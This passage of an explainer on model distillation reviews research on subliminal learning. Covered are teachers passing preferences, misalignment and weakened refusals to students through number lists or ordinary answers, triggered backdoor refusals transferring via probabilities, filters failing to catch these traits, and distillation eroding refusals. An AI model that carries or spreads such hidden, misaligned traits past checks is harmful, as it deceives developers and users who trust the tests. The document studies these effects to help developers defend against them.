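- The student starts as a fresh copy of the same model, without the owl prompt, and trains on those lists.
- The experimenters ask the student about its favourite animal and count how often it names the owl.

A second student, the control, trains on lists that the model wrote without the owl prompt. The control is necessary because training on any data can change a model's answers to such questions, as *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out.

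*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students of the owl teacher in the original experiment chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues also trained a teacher to be broadly misaligned, meaning it gave harmful or malicious answers to many kinds of question. They removed numbers with negative associations from its lists, but its students still became misaligned. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems.

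Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, give rates before and after training for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each case, a system prompt gave the teacher its trait and the student trained only on numbers:

| Trait | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
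| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Misaligned replies | 0% | 29.5% | 0% | 0.6% |

These are averages over runs that differed widely. For Qwen's tiger preference, the standard deviation was 26 points, three times the average gain. Qwen's misalignment result varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. In Llama, only the owl preference clearly passed to the student on average, and that result also varied widely.

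The evidence suggests that the filter didn't miss hidden references to the trait, although Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that she suspected it had. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers can't tell better than chance which trait they belong to. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate lists written with a panda preference from control lists, and its AUC was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. The same lists also usually have no effect on a student built on a different model, which is stronger evidence against a leak because that student should be able to read a hidden reference to owls just as well.

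### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer is to be expected when teacher and student start from the same weights. In their theorem, the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal, such as naming owls more often, and the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The student's step does not move it away from the teacher or make it worse at the teacher's goal.

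Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the proof. Let Δ_T be the change in the teacher's weights. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output on the student's training inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small change, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J·Δ_T. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent with step size η, its weights change by

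Δ_S = η · Jᵀ J Δ_T

To see whether the two changes point the same way, multiply them together:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The teacher moved in the direction that improves performance on its goal fastest. If the steps are small enough, a step with no component against that direction can't make performance on that goal worse.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Both weights start at zero. The model's liking for owls is a, and the number it writes is a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 0.2, so its number also becomes 0.2. The student is trained only to match that number. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.1 each. The student now writes 0.2 as well, and its liking for owls has gone from 0 to 0.1.

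Suppose a student from another family outputs the number b − a. To output 0.2, it raises b to 0.1 and lowers a to −0.1. It matches the teacher's number equally well, but its preference for owls falls. The proof requires the teacher and student to have the same J, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives from their shared starting point.

The theorem assumes identical starting weights, one small gradient step by each model, and a student trained directly on the teacher's outputs. Real students take many steps and are trained on numbers drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities and then filtered. The owl teacher doesn't fit the assumptions either, because its trait came from a system prompt, which doesn't change the weights. The theorem is closer to the experiments in which further training gave the teacher its trait.

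It also allows for no transfer at all, because J·Δ_T is zero if the outputs the student sees don't depend on the weights that changed. Zhang and Chen trained small networks to recognise both handwritten digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the same weights and copied only the teacher's digit outputs. A narrow network of the simplest type picked up about 41% of the confusion, while two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, picked up almost none.

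Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied training over many steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a digit classifier with three extra, meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same weights, saw only random noise and learned to copy the teacher's three extra outputs. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

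At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's update with the one that would most improve digit recognition. The two pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps, although their average cosine similarity was less than 0.01 (1 would mean the same direction). When they removed this small shared component from each update, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. In this network, the theorem's effect therefore builds up over many steps. The same explanation is less certain for large language models.

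### Students built on a different model

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained a Qwen2.5 student on data from a different model, according to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. Traits sometimes passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but not between model families.

Liu and colleagues tested whether traits pass between model families, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in all six cross-family pairings. To make transfer more likely, they used each student's original model to select the 10,000 lists that best matched the trait. Students still named owls only 0.8% to 2.1% of the time when the teacher came from a different family, compared with 7% to 29% when it came from the same family. Misaligned replies stayed below 1% in every cross-family pair, while a Qwen student with a Qwen teacher gave them 45% of the time.

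Traits can pass between model families when the teacher writes ordinary text instead of numbers. In *Subliminal learning across models* (2025), Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues had a Gemma model answer varied open-ended questions while favouring a subject such as New York City or Catholicism. After they removed answers that seemed to refer to the subject, Qwen and OLMo students trained on the rest still came to favour it about as strongly as Gemma students did.

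The authors say that this isn't strictly subliminal, because the text still has faint associations with the subject that any model could learn. For example, the New York teacher's answers often recommended public transport. Some students ended up with a related preference, such as Eastern Orthodoxy instead of Catholicism, which also suggests that they learned from meaning. One commenter on the post proposed calling this "subtle generalization" and keeping "subliminal learning" for transfer that depends on a shared model. The distinction is useful in practice because changing the base model protects only against transfer that depends on a shared model.

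### What the September 2026 reproduction found

Van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat the main GPT-4.1 experiments because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for those models. They reran the animal experiment on open models and added new traits, a new task and a new model, Ministral-8B. They did not rerun the experiments with misaligned teachers, code or worked mathematics.

The main result replicated. Qwen2.5-7B students usually named their teacher's animal more often than the control did, and the increases for eagles, pandas and phoenixes were larger than in the original. But for elephants, dogs and tigers, students named the animal less often than the control did.

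Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. The Qwen control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured him named him in about 78%. Preferences for actors also seemed to transfer better than those for animals, but the difference was not significant.

In another version, the teacher continued chess openings instead of lists of numbers. Traits still passed to the student, but less strongly. Restricting the teacher to one-digit or two-digit numbers strengthened the effect for almost every animal. The experimenters had expected it to weaken, because they thought smaller numbers would leave less room for a hidden signal.

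The largest differences were between models. Qwen showed the strongest effect, Gemma a weaker one and Ministral almost none, for any trait or task. The reason is unknown.

Training on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal also damaged the Qwen students. The share of their responses that just named an animal, as requested, fell from about 99% to 50%. Most of the other responses were neither clear answers nor refusals, so these students differed from the original in more than their favourite animal.

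### How the numbers carry the trait

A model has far more tokens than internal dimensions, so unrelated tokens have to share some dimensions. *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning* (Zur, Ying and colleagues, 2025) made the early proposal that raising the probability of a number such as 087 can therefore also raise the probability of "owl". A student that learns to write 087 more often would then name owls more often.

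Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested the role of entangled tokens in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that students still picked up the trait when trained only on tokens that weren't entangled with it, so entanglement may contribute to transfer but isn't necessary for it.

Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the signal to a small share of tokens, which they call divergence tokens, where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. At most other positions in a list, an owl teacher and a cat teacher would write the same number, so the student can't learn the difference there. This finding doesn't explain how a few changed numbers produce a liking for owls.

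Blank and colleagues propose an answer to that. The owl prompt shifts the teacher's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the question. A student that learns to write the teacher's numbers acquires a similar shift, and the same shift makes it name owls when someone asks about animals. They tested this in several ways:

- When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote its lists, with the owl prompt still in place, students picked up almost nothing.
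- When they added the direction to a teacher without the owl prompt, its lists passed on the trait.
- When they reset a trained student along its own learned direction, more than half of the trait disappeared.

The account also helps predict which traits will transfer. For some animals, adding the direction to an untrained model hardly changes its answers, and students didn't pick up those traits either. Across 16 animals, the two effects had a correlation of 0.75.

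Liu and colleagues' results support a similar mechanism. They measure the ratio of a list's probability under the trait prompt to its probability under neutral prompts. Averaged over the teacher's own lists, the logarithm of this ratio is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative, and the data as a whole always lean towards the trait. The measure hardly predicted how far a single training step moved the student in the trait's direction (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). Over 200 steps, as the tiny and unreliable effects of individual lists added up, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85 for groups of lists sorted by the measure.

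Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, partly disagree. They found the expected direction in students whose teacher had its activations shifted directly, but not in students of a prompted teacher, even though the trait had transferred. The two research teams used different models and compared the students with different directions. Blank and colleagues took theirs from the owl prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests such as "Tell me about owls". This may explain the conflict, but nobody has tested it.

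Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights that teacher and student share. Transfer grew 1.9-fold in a Gemma model and 1.3-fold in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if it relied on meaningful links between owls and numbers. The links therefore seem to be accidents of a particular set of weights, which would explain why they don't work in other model families.

The shared direction has the strongest support of the three proposals, because experimenters could weaken or produce the trait by changing the direction alone. It is compatible with divergence tokens, which would be where the student learns the direction. But Blank and colleagues saw traits pass through numbers only when training changed a small set of weights added to the student, not when it changed all of the student's weights. The evidence may therefore have little bearing on developers who train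 whole models.

### How much altered safety behaviour reaches the student

Most of these experiments use harmless preferences. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (June 2026), König, Kazmi and colleagues measured how much a weakness in safety training transfers. They shifted a teacher's activations so that it refused fewer harmful requests, then had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained a student built on the same model on those answers, and a control student on answers from the unaltered teacher.

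The transfer ratio compares the student's change with the teacher's:

τ = (student's compliance − control student's compliance) / (altered teacher's compliance − original teacher's compliance)

A ratio of 0 means none of the change reached the student, and 1 means all of it did. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with. The unaltered Qwen2.5-7B teacher complied with 4 and its student with 6. The unaltered Llama-2-7B teacher complied with 1 and its student with 2.

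| Strength of the shift | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | τ | Llama teacher | Llama student | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

Llama students hardly changed until their teacher complied with nearly everything, while Qwen students changed steadily. At the strongest shift, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were incoherent, which makes that row less reliable for Llama.

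The experiment is small, with 100 requests, one model as judge and two models of about 7 billion weights. It also lacks a control student whose teacher had been shifted in a random direction, which would show whether the damage is specific to refusal. The answers were ordinary text, and the filter removed only repetitive or failed ones, so some of the transfer may come from a more compliant tone that any model could have copied.

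### Which checks work

Filtering the data for references to the trait does not stop the transfer. Gisler and colleagues had teachers paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and discarded any paraphrase that a second model judged to have changed the meaning. The dolphin teacher's students still named dolphins 19 points more often than the control did, and the eagle teacher's students named eagles 11 points more often. The gain was less than 3 points for wolves and elephants, and was not significant for owls. When the dolphin and eagle teachers paraphrased sentences that insulted their own animal, the gains were about the same, at 18 and 13 points.

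*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a more promising way to inspect the data, which uses the base model to search for the system prompt that would make the data most probable. In theory, no prompt can fit the data better than the one the teacher had. The program first learns a prompt made of numbers instead of words, then has the model put it into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. The result named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists, compared with 7 for the best earlier method. The program was less reliable when the experimenters had shifted the teacher's activations instead of using a prompt, and it needs access to the model's weights.

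The cross-family results show that using a different base model for the student than for the teacher works well against traits hidden in numbers. It doesn't work when the student trains on the teacher's answers to broad questions, which is closer to how developers normally use distillation. It also means developers can't start the student from weights related to the teacher's, as they often do.

Tests of the student can find a trait only if they cover it. A developer who checks only for harmful answers would not notice that the student has a new favourite politician. A clean result also applies only to the student tested, so someone who reuses a dataset can't rely on tests of an earlier student. Some datasets had no effect on Hu and colleagues' student but passed on the trait when they trained another one slightly differently, for example by adjusting only the table that turns tokens into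 numbers.

A developer who knows which trait to look for can limit its transfer during training. Liu and colleagues add a penalty whenever the student moves too far in the trait's direction. In Qwen, this cut misaligned replies from 29.5% to 6.4% and owl answers from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In Llama, owl answers fell from 17.8% to 0.6%, but accuracy dropped by about 4 points.

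A more general method, liminal training, can be used without knowing the trait. It keeps the student's outputs close to the original's early in training, then gradually relaxes the constraint. It had reduced transfer in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit classifier it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each dataset and testing that model directly. Testing the teachers would have given the clearest warning in König and colleagues' experiment, because the altered teachers complied with far more harmful requests than their students did. This test requires access to the teacher and to any system prompt it had when it wrote the data.

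## What ordinary distillation keeps and loses

Developers usually distil by having the teacher answer ordinary questions rather than produce lists of numbers. They train the student on those answers or on the probabilities the teacher gave to each token, and this choice affects what else the student learns.

### Training on probabilities or on sampled text

Suppose a text begins "The soup was", and the teacher continues with "hot" with a probability of 0.6, "cold" with 0.3 and "salty" with 0.1. If the developer can see these probabilities, p, training can pull the student's own probabilities, q, towards them by minimising the KL divergence at every position in the text:

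L = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where v runs over the vocabulary. This loss is zero only when the student also gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

If the developer has only the teacher's text, it contains just one of the three words, say "hot". The loss is then

L = −ln q(hot)

which falls to zero as the student's probability for "hot" approaches 1. Nothing in this example shows the student that "cold" was half as likely as "hot", or that "salty" was possible at all.

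If the teacher continued the same text thousands of times, the second loss would average −Σ p(v) · ln q(v). That is the first loss plus a constant, so both would lead to the same student. But the same context rarely comes up twice in training data, so the student has to estimate the teacher's probabilities from similar contexts. Many developers can only use the second loss, because few APIs return probabilities. Teachers and students from different families also tend to split text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be matched directly.

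Training a student on its teacher's text may make it overconfident. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answer biomedical questions, and trained ten even smaller students on one sampled answer per question. The students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's. When the students were trained on five sampled answers per question, their answers were closer to the correct ones (average similarity rose from 0.32 to 0.35), and their variability followed the teacher's more closely (R² rose from 0.07 to 0.14).

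The evidence is mixed, however. In another of Cui and Pei's experiments, 20 students with the same training answers and starting weights varied slightly more than their teacher. Classifiers that learned only the teacher's top choice for each handwritten digit were also about as uncertain as the teacher. The narrowing may not be as strong in large modern models.

### Correct answers that shift later decisions

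In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a student picks up a teacher's bad habits when it trains only on correct answers to science questions. They used two altered versions of Qwen3-32B, one trained to accept a risk of harm to people and the other to avoid it. The training used 22 scenarios, generated by Claude Fable 5, that each end in a decision.

The effect was measured with ManagerBench, a test in which a model runs an operation and has to choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. The harm-avoidance rate is the share of these scenarios in which the model takes the safer option. The alterations barely changed the teachers' general abilities or how often they complied with harmful requests.

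All the teachers then answered the same 16,364 science and technology questions, with their reasoning written out. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer from each teacher. The resulting datasets covered identical questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained students from three other model lines on them. The table shows harm-avoidance rates for the teachers and for the two students with the largest differences:

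| Teacher | Teacher's own rate | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Unaltered | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |

The two altered teachers were 31.4 points apart. Their Qwen students were 27.7 points apart and their Granite students 23.5, so these students kept most of the difference between their teachers. The third student, Ministral-8B, shifted in the same directions.

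Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. On new science questions, the Qwen students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers scored 57.9% and 56.0% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Students' compliance with harmful requests did not consistently follow their teacher's either. Avoiding harm also had a drawback, because students of the harm-avoiding teacher became more reluctant to act when only property was at risk.

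The effect was weaker with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Ministral students still ranked in the expected order, but the Granite students hardly differed. The altered Mistral teachers were 26.8 points apart, nearly as far as the Qwen ones, so the weaker effect probably isn't due to the teachers being too similar. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. They also made their teachers differ on purpose, and two ordinary teachers might well differ less.

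Number sequences mostly failed to transfer traits to a different model family, but ordinary answers transferred them here. Divergence tokens, where the two teachers would write different things, again account for part of the effect. They made up about 2% of positions in the answers and were often unremarkable words such as "how" and "rather". Tang and Yen trained new students on the full answers but left those positions out of the loss.

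Leaving out these tokens reduced the gap between the students from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen. Leaving out the same number of other positions had little effect, with gaps of 26.1 and 27.1. So these few tokens have a disproportionately large effect on the gap, but they don't account for all of it. Excluding them requires comparison with a second teacher that has the opposite disposition, which a developer with one suspect teacher doesn't have.

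The difference also remained after another model rewrote the answers. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase the answers, then trained all three kinds of student on each paraphrased set. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting one. When Granite paraphrased the answers, the gap was 26.5 points for Qwen students and 7.3 for Granite students.

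Rewriting the teacher's answers can also shift the student's behaviour. When Granite rewrote the unaltered teacher's answers, Qwen students trained on them avoided harm 18.6 points more often than the untrained model. When Ministral rewrote them, the students avoided harm 14.5 points less often than the untrained model. A developer who uses a second model to clean up a dataset therefore has to check that model too.

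A student can pick up a teacher's tendency to accept or avoid harm without training on text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores them, using the probability it assigns to each token. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than those scored by the harm-avoiding teacher, by 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 points for Granite.

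### Rare behaviour needs the probabilities

Some behaviours, such as a willingness to accept harm, can affect a few words in almost any answer. Others appear only under a rare condition, so ordinary answers may contain no trace of them. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained some teacher models on a benchmark, which should affect many answers, and trained others to refuse any request containing a particular trigger but otherwise behave normally.

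Students then trained on number sequences or on answers to ordinary questions, using either the teacher's sampled text or its probabilities. The table gives averages over four students with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The first two rows show accuracy on the benchmarks GPQA and ARC-Challenge, and the last shows how often the students refused when the trigger was present:

| Property | Before | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Answers, text | Answers, probabilities |
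|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 26.3% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 72.7% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| Planted refusal | 0.8% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

The teachers refused at least 99% of triggered requests, but students trained on the teachers' text almost never did. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities picked up much of the behaviour, refusing 57.5% of triggered requests for the trigger that transferred best and 31% on average across the four triggers that Mansurov and colleagues tried.

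Suppose the planted behaviour raises the teacher's chance of refusing an ordinary question to one in a thousand. If the student is trained on 3,000 sampled answers, its data would contain about three refusals, whereas if it is trained on the teacher's probabilities for those answers, its data would contain the raised value 3,000 times.

The evidence for benchmark knowledge is weaker, especially for number sequences. A small Qwen student gained 3.5 points on GPQA after training on numbers from a teacher that had studied the benchmark, and 2.0 points when the teacher had not. The difference is three of the 198 questions, and most of the experiments used a single training run. The same comparison on ARC-Challenge gave a difference of 8.9 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. The two Gemma students hardly improved on that test, though one already scored 89%.

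Training on sampled text therefore gives the student some protection against inheriting the teacher's rare conditional behaviours, but little against its general dispositions. This protection is unreliable because it holds only if the triggering condition never arises while the teacher generates the data.

### Copied mistakes

When the developer does use probabilities, the student may copy the teacher's mistakes more readily than its correct answers. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained over 4,000 small models, most of them to recognise images or sounds. To see what the teacher contributed, they compared each student with a control that started from the same weights but learned without the teacher.

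In one experiment, the teachers were image classifiers that got about 64% of test images right. On images the teacher got wrong, students gave the same wrong answer about 12 percentage points more often than controls did. Overall, students disagreed with the teacher on 13.6% of images and controls on 19.6%. These figures imply that agreement on images the teacher got right rose by only about 3 percentage points.

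Part of the imbalance is expected because the controls also learn from the correct labels. They already agree with the teacher on most images it gets right, so agreement has more room to grow on the images it gets wrong. The result still matters to a developer because most of the extra similarity to the teacher was shared errors. With teachers that fitted their training images almost perfectly, the corresponding rise was only about 0.2 points, because their probabilities add almost no information beyond the labels.

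Mason-Williams and colleagues also replaced the teacher with one that gives every class the same probability, and so provides no information about the right answer. At the best setting, students of this uniform teacher reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for students of the real teacher and 64.0% for controls. Some of the benefit of distillation therefore seems to come from discouraging overconfidence, which doesn't require any information from the teacher. These classifiers are far simpler than chat models, whose teachers often provide a lot of information that the student's other training data doesn't contain.

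### Lost refusals

Distillation can also weaken safety training that the student already had, even if the teacher and data are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models of 2 to 3 billion weights from larger models of the same families, using 15,000 everyday instructions with reference answers. Half of the loss came from the reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities.

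One group of students saw the data in the model's chat template and another saw it as plain text. Afterwards, all of them received harmful requests in the chat template, as they would in normal use. The table shows the percentage of requests they complied with on two benchmarks:

| Student | SORRY-Bench: before | Plain text | Chat template | HarmBench: before | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
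| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Every student became more compliant after training with the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on the markers for the user's and assistant's turns, and that training on thousands of helpful answers after those markers weakens the link. Training with the chat template also changed the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. Its cosine similarity to the original direction was between 0.53 and 0.75, compared with at least 0.97 in all three models after training on plain text. Four-bit rounding, by contrast, could remove refusals while leaving this direction almost unchanged.

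The teacher can't be the only cause, because ordinary fine-tuning without a teacher sometimes had about the same effect as distillation. After fine-tuning on the same reference answers in the chat template, Gemma complied with 53.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests and Qwen with 31.9% of the HarmBench requests. But on HarmBench, distillation damaged two of the models more than fine-tuning did. Llama complied with 39.8% of requests after distillation and 22.5% after fine-tuning, and Gemma's rates were 19.6% and 13.3% respectively.

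Plain-text training is an easy remedy, but it has two drawbacks. The students learned less from it, scoring about 24 instead of 29 for overlap with reference answers (the originals scored 20 to 22). The protection also largely disappears when requests are in plain text, like the training data. Gemma complied with 41.0% of plain-text SORRY-Bench requests after this training, up from 19.9% before it.

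Mixing the two formats equally gave nearly the full gain in usefulness. Llama's compliance on HarmBench was 23.1%, lower than with either format alone, but Gemma's on SORRY-Bench was still 38.9%. Using the chat template for only the teacher or only the student worked better, keeping compliance within 2.3 points of the original for both models on both benchmarks. Budathoki and colleagues consider the student's template the main cause of the damage, but their figures fit better with the damage arising when both teacher and student use the chat template.

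Training a student on safety data doesn't necessarily make it safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became easier to prompt into giving harmful answers after training on a teacher's refusals. Such attempts succeeded against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, only 3.1% of the time.

Later safety training can repair some of the damage. Tang and Yen tried preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It raised harm avoidance from 28.1% to 65.5% in the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher. Harm avoidance in the student of the unaltered teacher also rose, to 72.5%, leaving a gap of 7 points. For Qwen, the remaining gap was 12.8 points. Simple fine-tuning on safe answers made the students less safe. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four, and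 compliance on HarmBench rose to at least 60%.

Another option is to distil the refusals themselves. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses on-policy distillation with a teacher altered to refuse more readily. The altered teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students did not pick up this excessive refusal.

A developer who downloads a finished student may not have the data it learned from. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, use unrelated public text instead to estimate which weight changes would disturb the student's general behaviour. They then make one step towards preferred answers:

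new weights = old weights − β · (G + λI)⁻¹ · g

Here g is the direction of weight change that makes the preferred answers less likely relative to the rejected ones. G measures how strongly each weight change affects the model's predictions on the public text, so its inverse shrinks the step in directions that affect those predictions strongly. The number β sets the step size, and λ keeps the inverse stable.

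On models of up to 1.2 billion weights, this improved a log-odds score for truthfulness or ethical judgement by 1.6% to 8.6%, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. These gains in the score don't translate into equal reductions in false or unethical answers. Shubham and colleagues did not test whether the method restores refusals.

### Training on the output of earlier students

A student model can be the teacher for another model, and text from AI models also ends up on the web, where developers collect training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a model on real data, trained the next one on its output, and repeated this over several generations. The models got steadily worse, an effect known as model collapse.

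Rare outputs are the first to go. Suppose a model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 texts, and each new model trains on 1,000 texts from the one before and simply reproduces the frequencies it sees. The chance that the first batch doesn't contain the answer at all is

(1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

Once the answer is missing from a batch, no later model can produce it. If it survives, its frequency drifts at random, and it can still disappear later. It has a 53% chance of being gone after two generations and about an 84% chance after ten. An answer that makes up a tenth of the texts would almost certainly survive.

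Real language models generalise, so they may still produce outputs missing from their training data, but developers often sample only the more probable tokens, which removes rare outputs faster. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites an analysis in which the rare end of the distribution is cut off rather than evenly weakened. It also notes that language models in such a loop can stay fluent while becoming less factually accurate, so average quality is a poor warning sign. When people copy files, they can use a hash to stop errors from building up, but no such check exists for a student that is supposed to differ from its teacher.

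The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues was that developers don't usually throw their old data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the real data and added each generation's output to it. To see why this helps, suppose each model only estimates an average from n values with variance σ², then generates n new values around its estimate.

If each generation trains only on the latest values, it adds a fresh error to the errors before it. After k generations, the variance of the estimate is k · σ²/n, which grows without limit. If it keeps all the earlier values, the new ones make up only 1/k of the data, so their error counts for only 1/k as much. The variance is then

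σ²/n · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which never exceeds 1.65 · σ²/n, however many generations follow. Keeping the original data also means that a rare answer they contain can't disappear from the training set.

Later researchers broadly agree that real data are necessary but dispute whether they are sufficient. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) mentions a follow-up experiment in which the error levelled off when data accumulated. But it cites one paper arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and another showing that collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data.

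Some of this disagreement may come from different definitions of collapse. In the example above, the error after ten generations is 10 times that of the first model if each generation discards the old data, and 1.55 times if it keeps them. Training on ten batches of real data would instead reduce the error to a tenth of the first model's. Keeping the old data therefore stops the error from growing without limit, but the resulting model is still much worse than one trained on the same amount of real data.

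The web doesn't exactly match either experiment, since people keep adding new text while the share written by AI grows. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a closer test, in which every generation receives some new real data and a growing amount of synthetic text, and the experimenters count the generations until performance falls below a set level. Developers who distil usually filter the teacher's answers and often use a teacher much stronger than the student. A single round of distillation under those conditions is very different from the closed loop in which models collapse.

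## Rebuilding a model from part of it: Open-R1, new training runs and adapters

A developer may want to reproduce a model without having everything used to make it. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is a well-documented case. Anyone can download R1's weights and make a bit-identical copy, but DeepSeek did not publish everything needed to train the model again. Within weeks of the release, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing parts.

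### What DeepSeek released and what was missing

According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek released the weights of R1, of an earlier version called R1-Zero, and of six smaller models distilled from R1's data. It also released code for running the models and a sample of the data. Hugging Face's February progress report, *Open R1* (2025), identifies two missing pieces, the training pipeline and the synthetic data (text that R1 wrote for training other models).

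DeepSeek described its training method in detail and added more about its training data after comments from peer reviewers, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports. To make the data for the small models, DeepSeek had an unfinished version of R1 answer each problem in a large set several times and kept only the correct answers, which gave about 600,000 examples of reasoning. It then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained each small model on the combined set.

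### How close the rebuilt models came

The main page of Hugging Face's *Open R1* project lists three steps: rebuild the small distilled models, repeat the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, and take a base model through all the stages of training. It marks only the first step as complete.

Hugging Face used R1 itself to replace missing training data. Using 512 GPUs, it had R1 generate at least two solutions to each of 400,000 mathematics problems. A program compared the final answers with known ones, and a Llama model rechecked some of the rejected solutions. This left about 220,000 problems with a correct solution. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on part of this set, solved 36.7% of the AIME 2024 competition problems. DeepSeek's own 7-billion-weight model solved 43.3% in the same test, a difference of two problems out of 30.

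By May 2025, Hugging Face had a broader set of 350,000 solutions in mathematics, programming and science. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* gives scores for the model trained on it. The last column adds other measurements of DeepSeek's model, by Hugging Face or by DeepSeek:

| Benchmark | Rebuilt model | DeepSeek's model, same test | DeepSeek's model, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7% | 51.3% | 43.3%, 50.8%, 55.5% |
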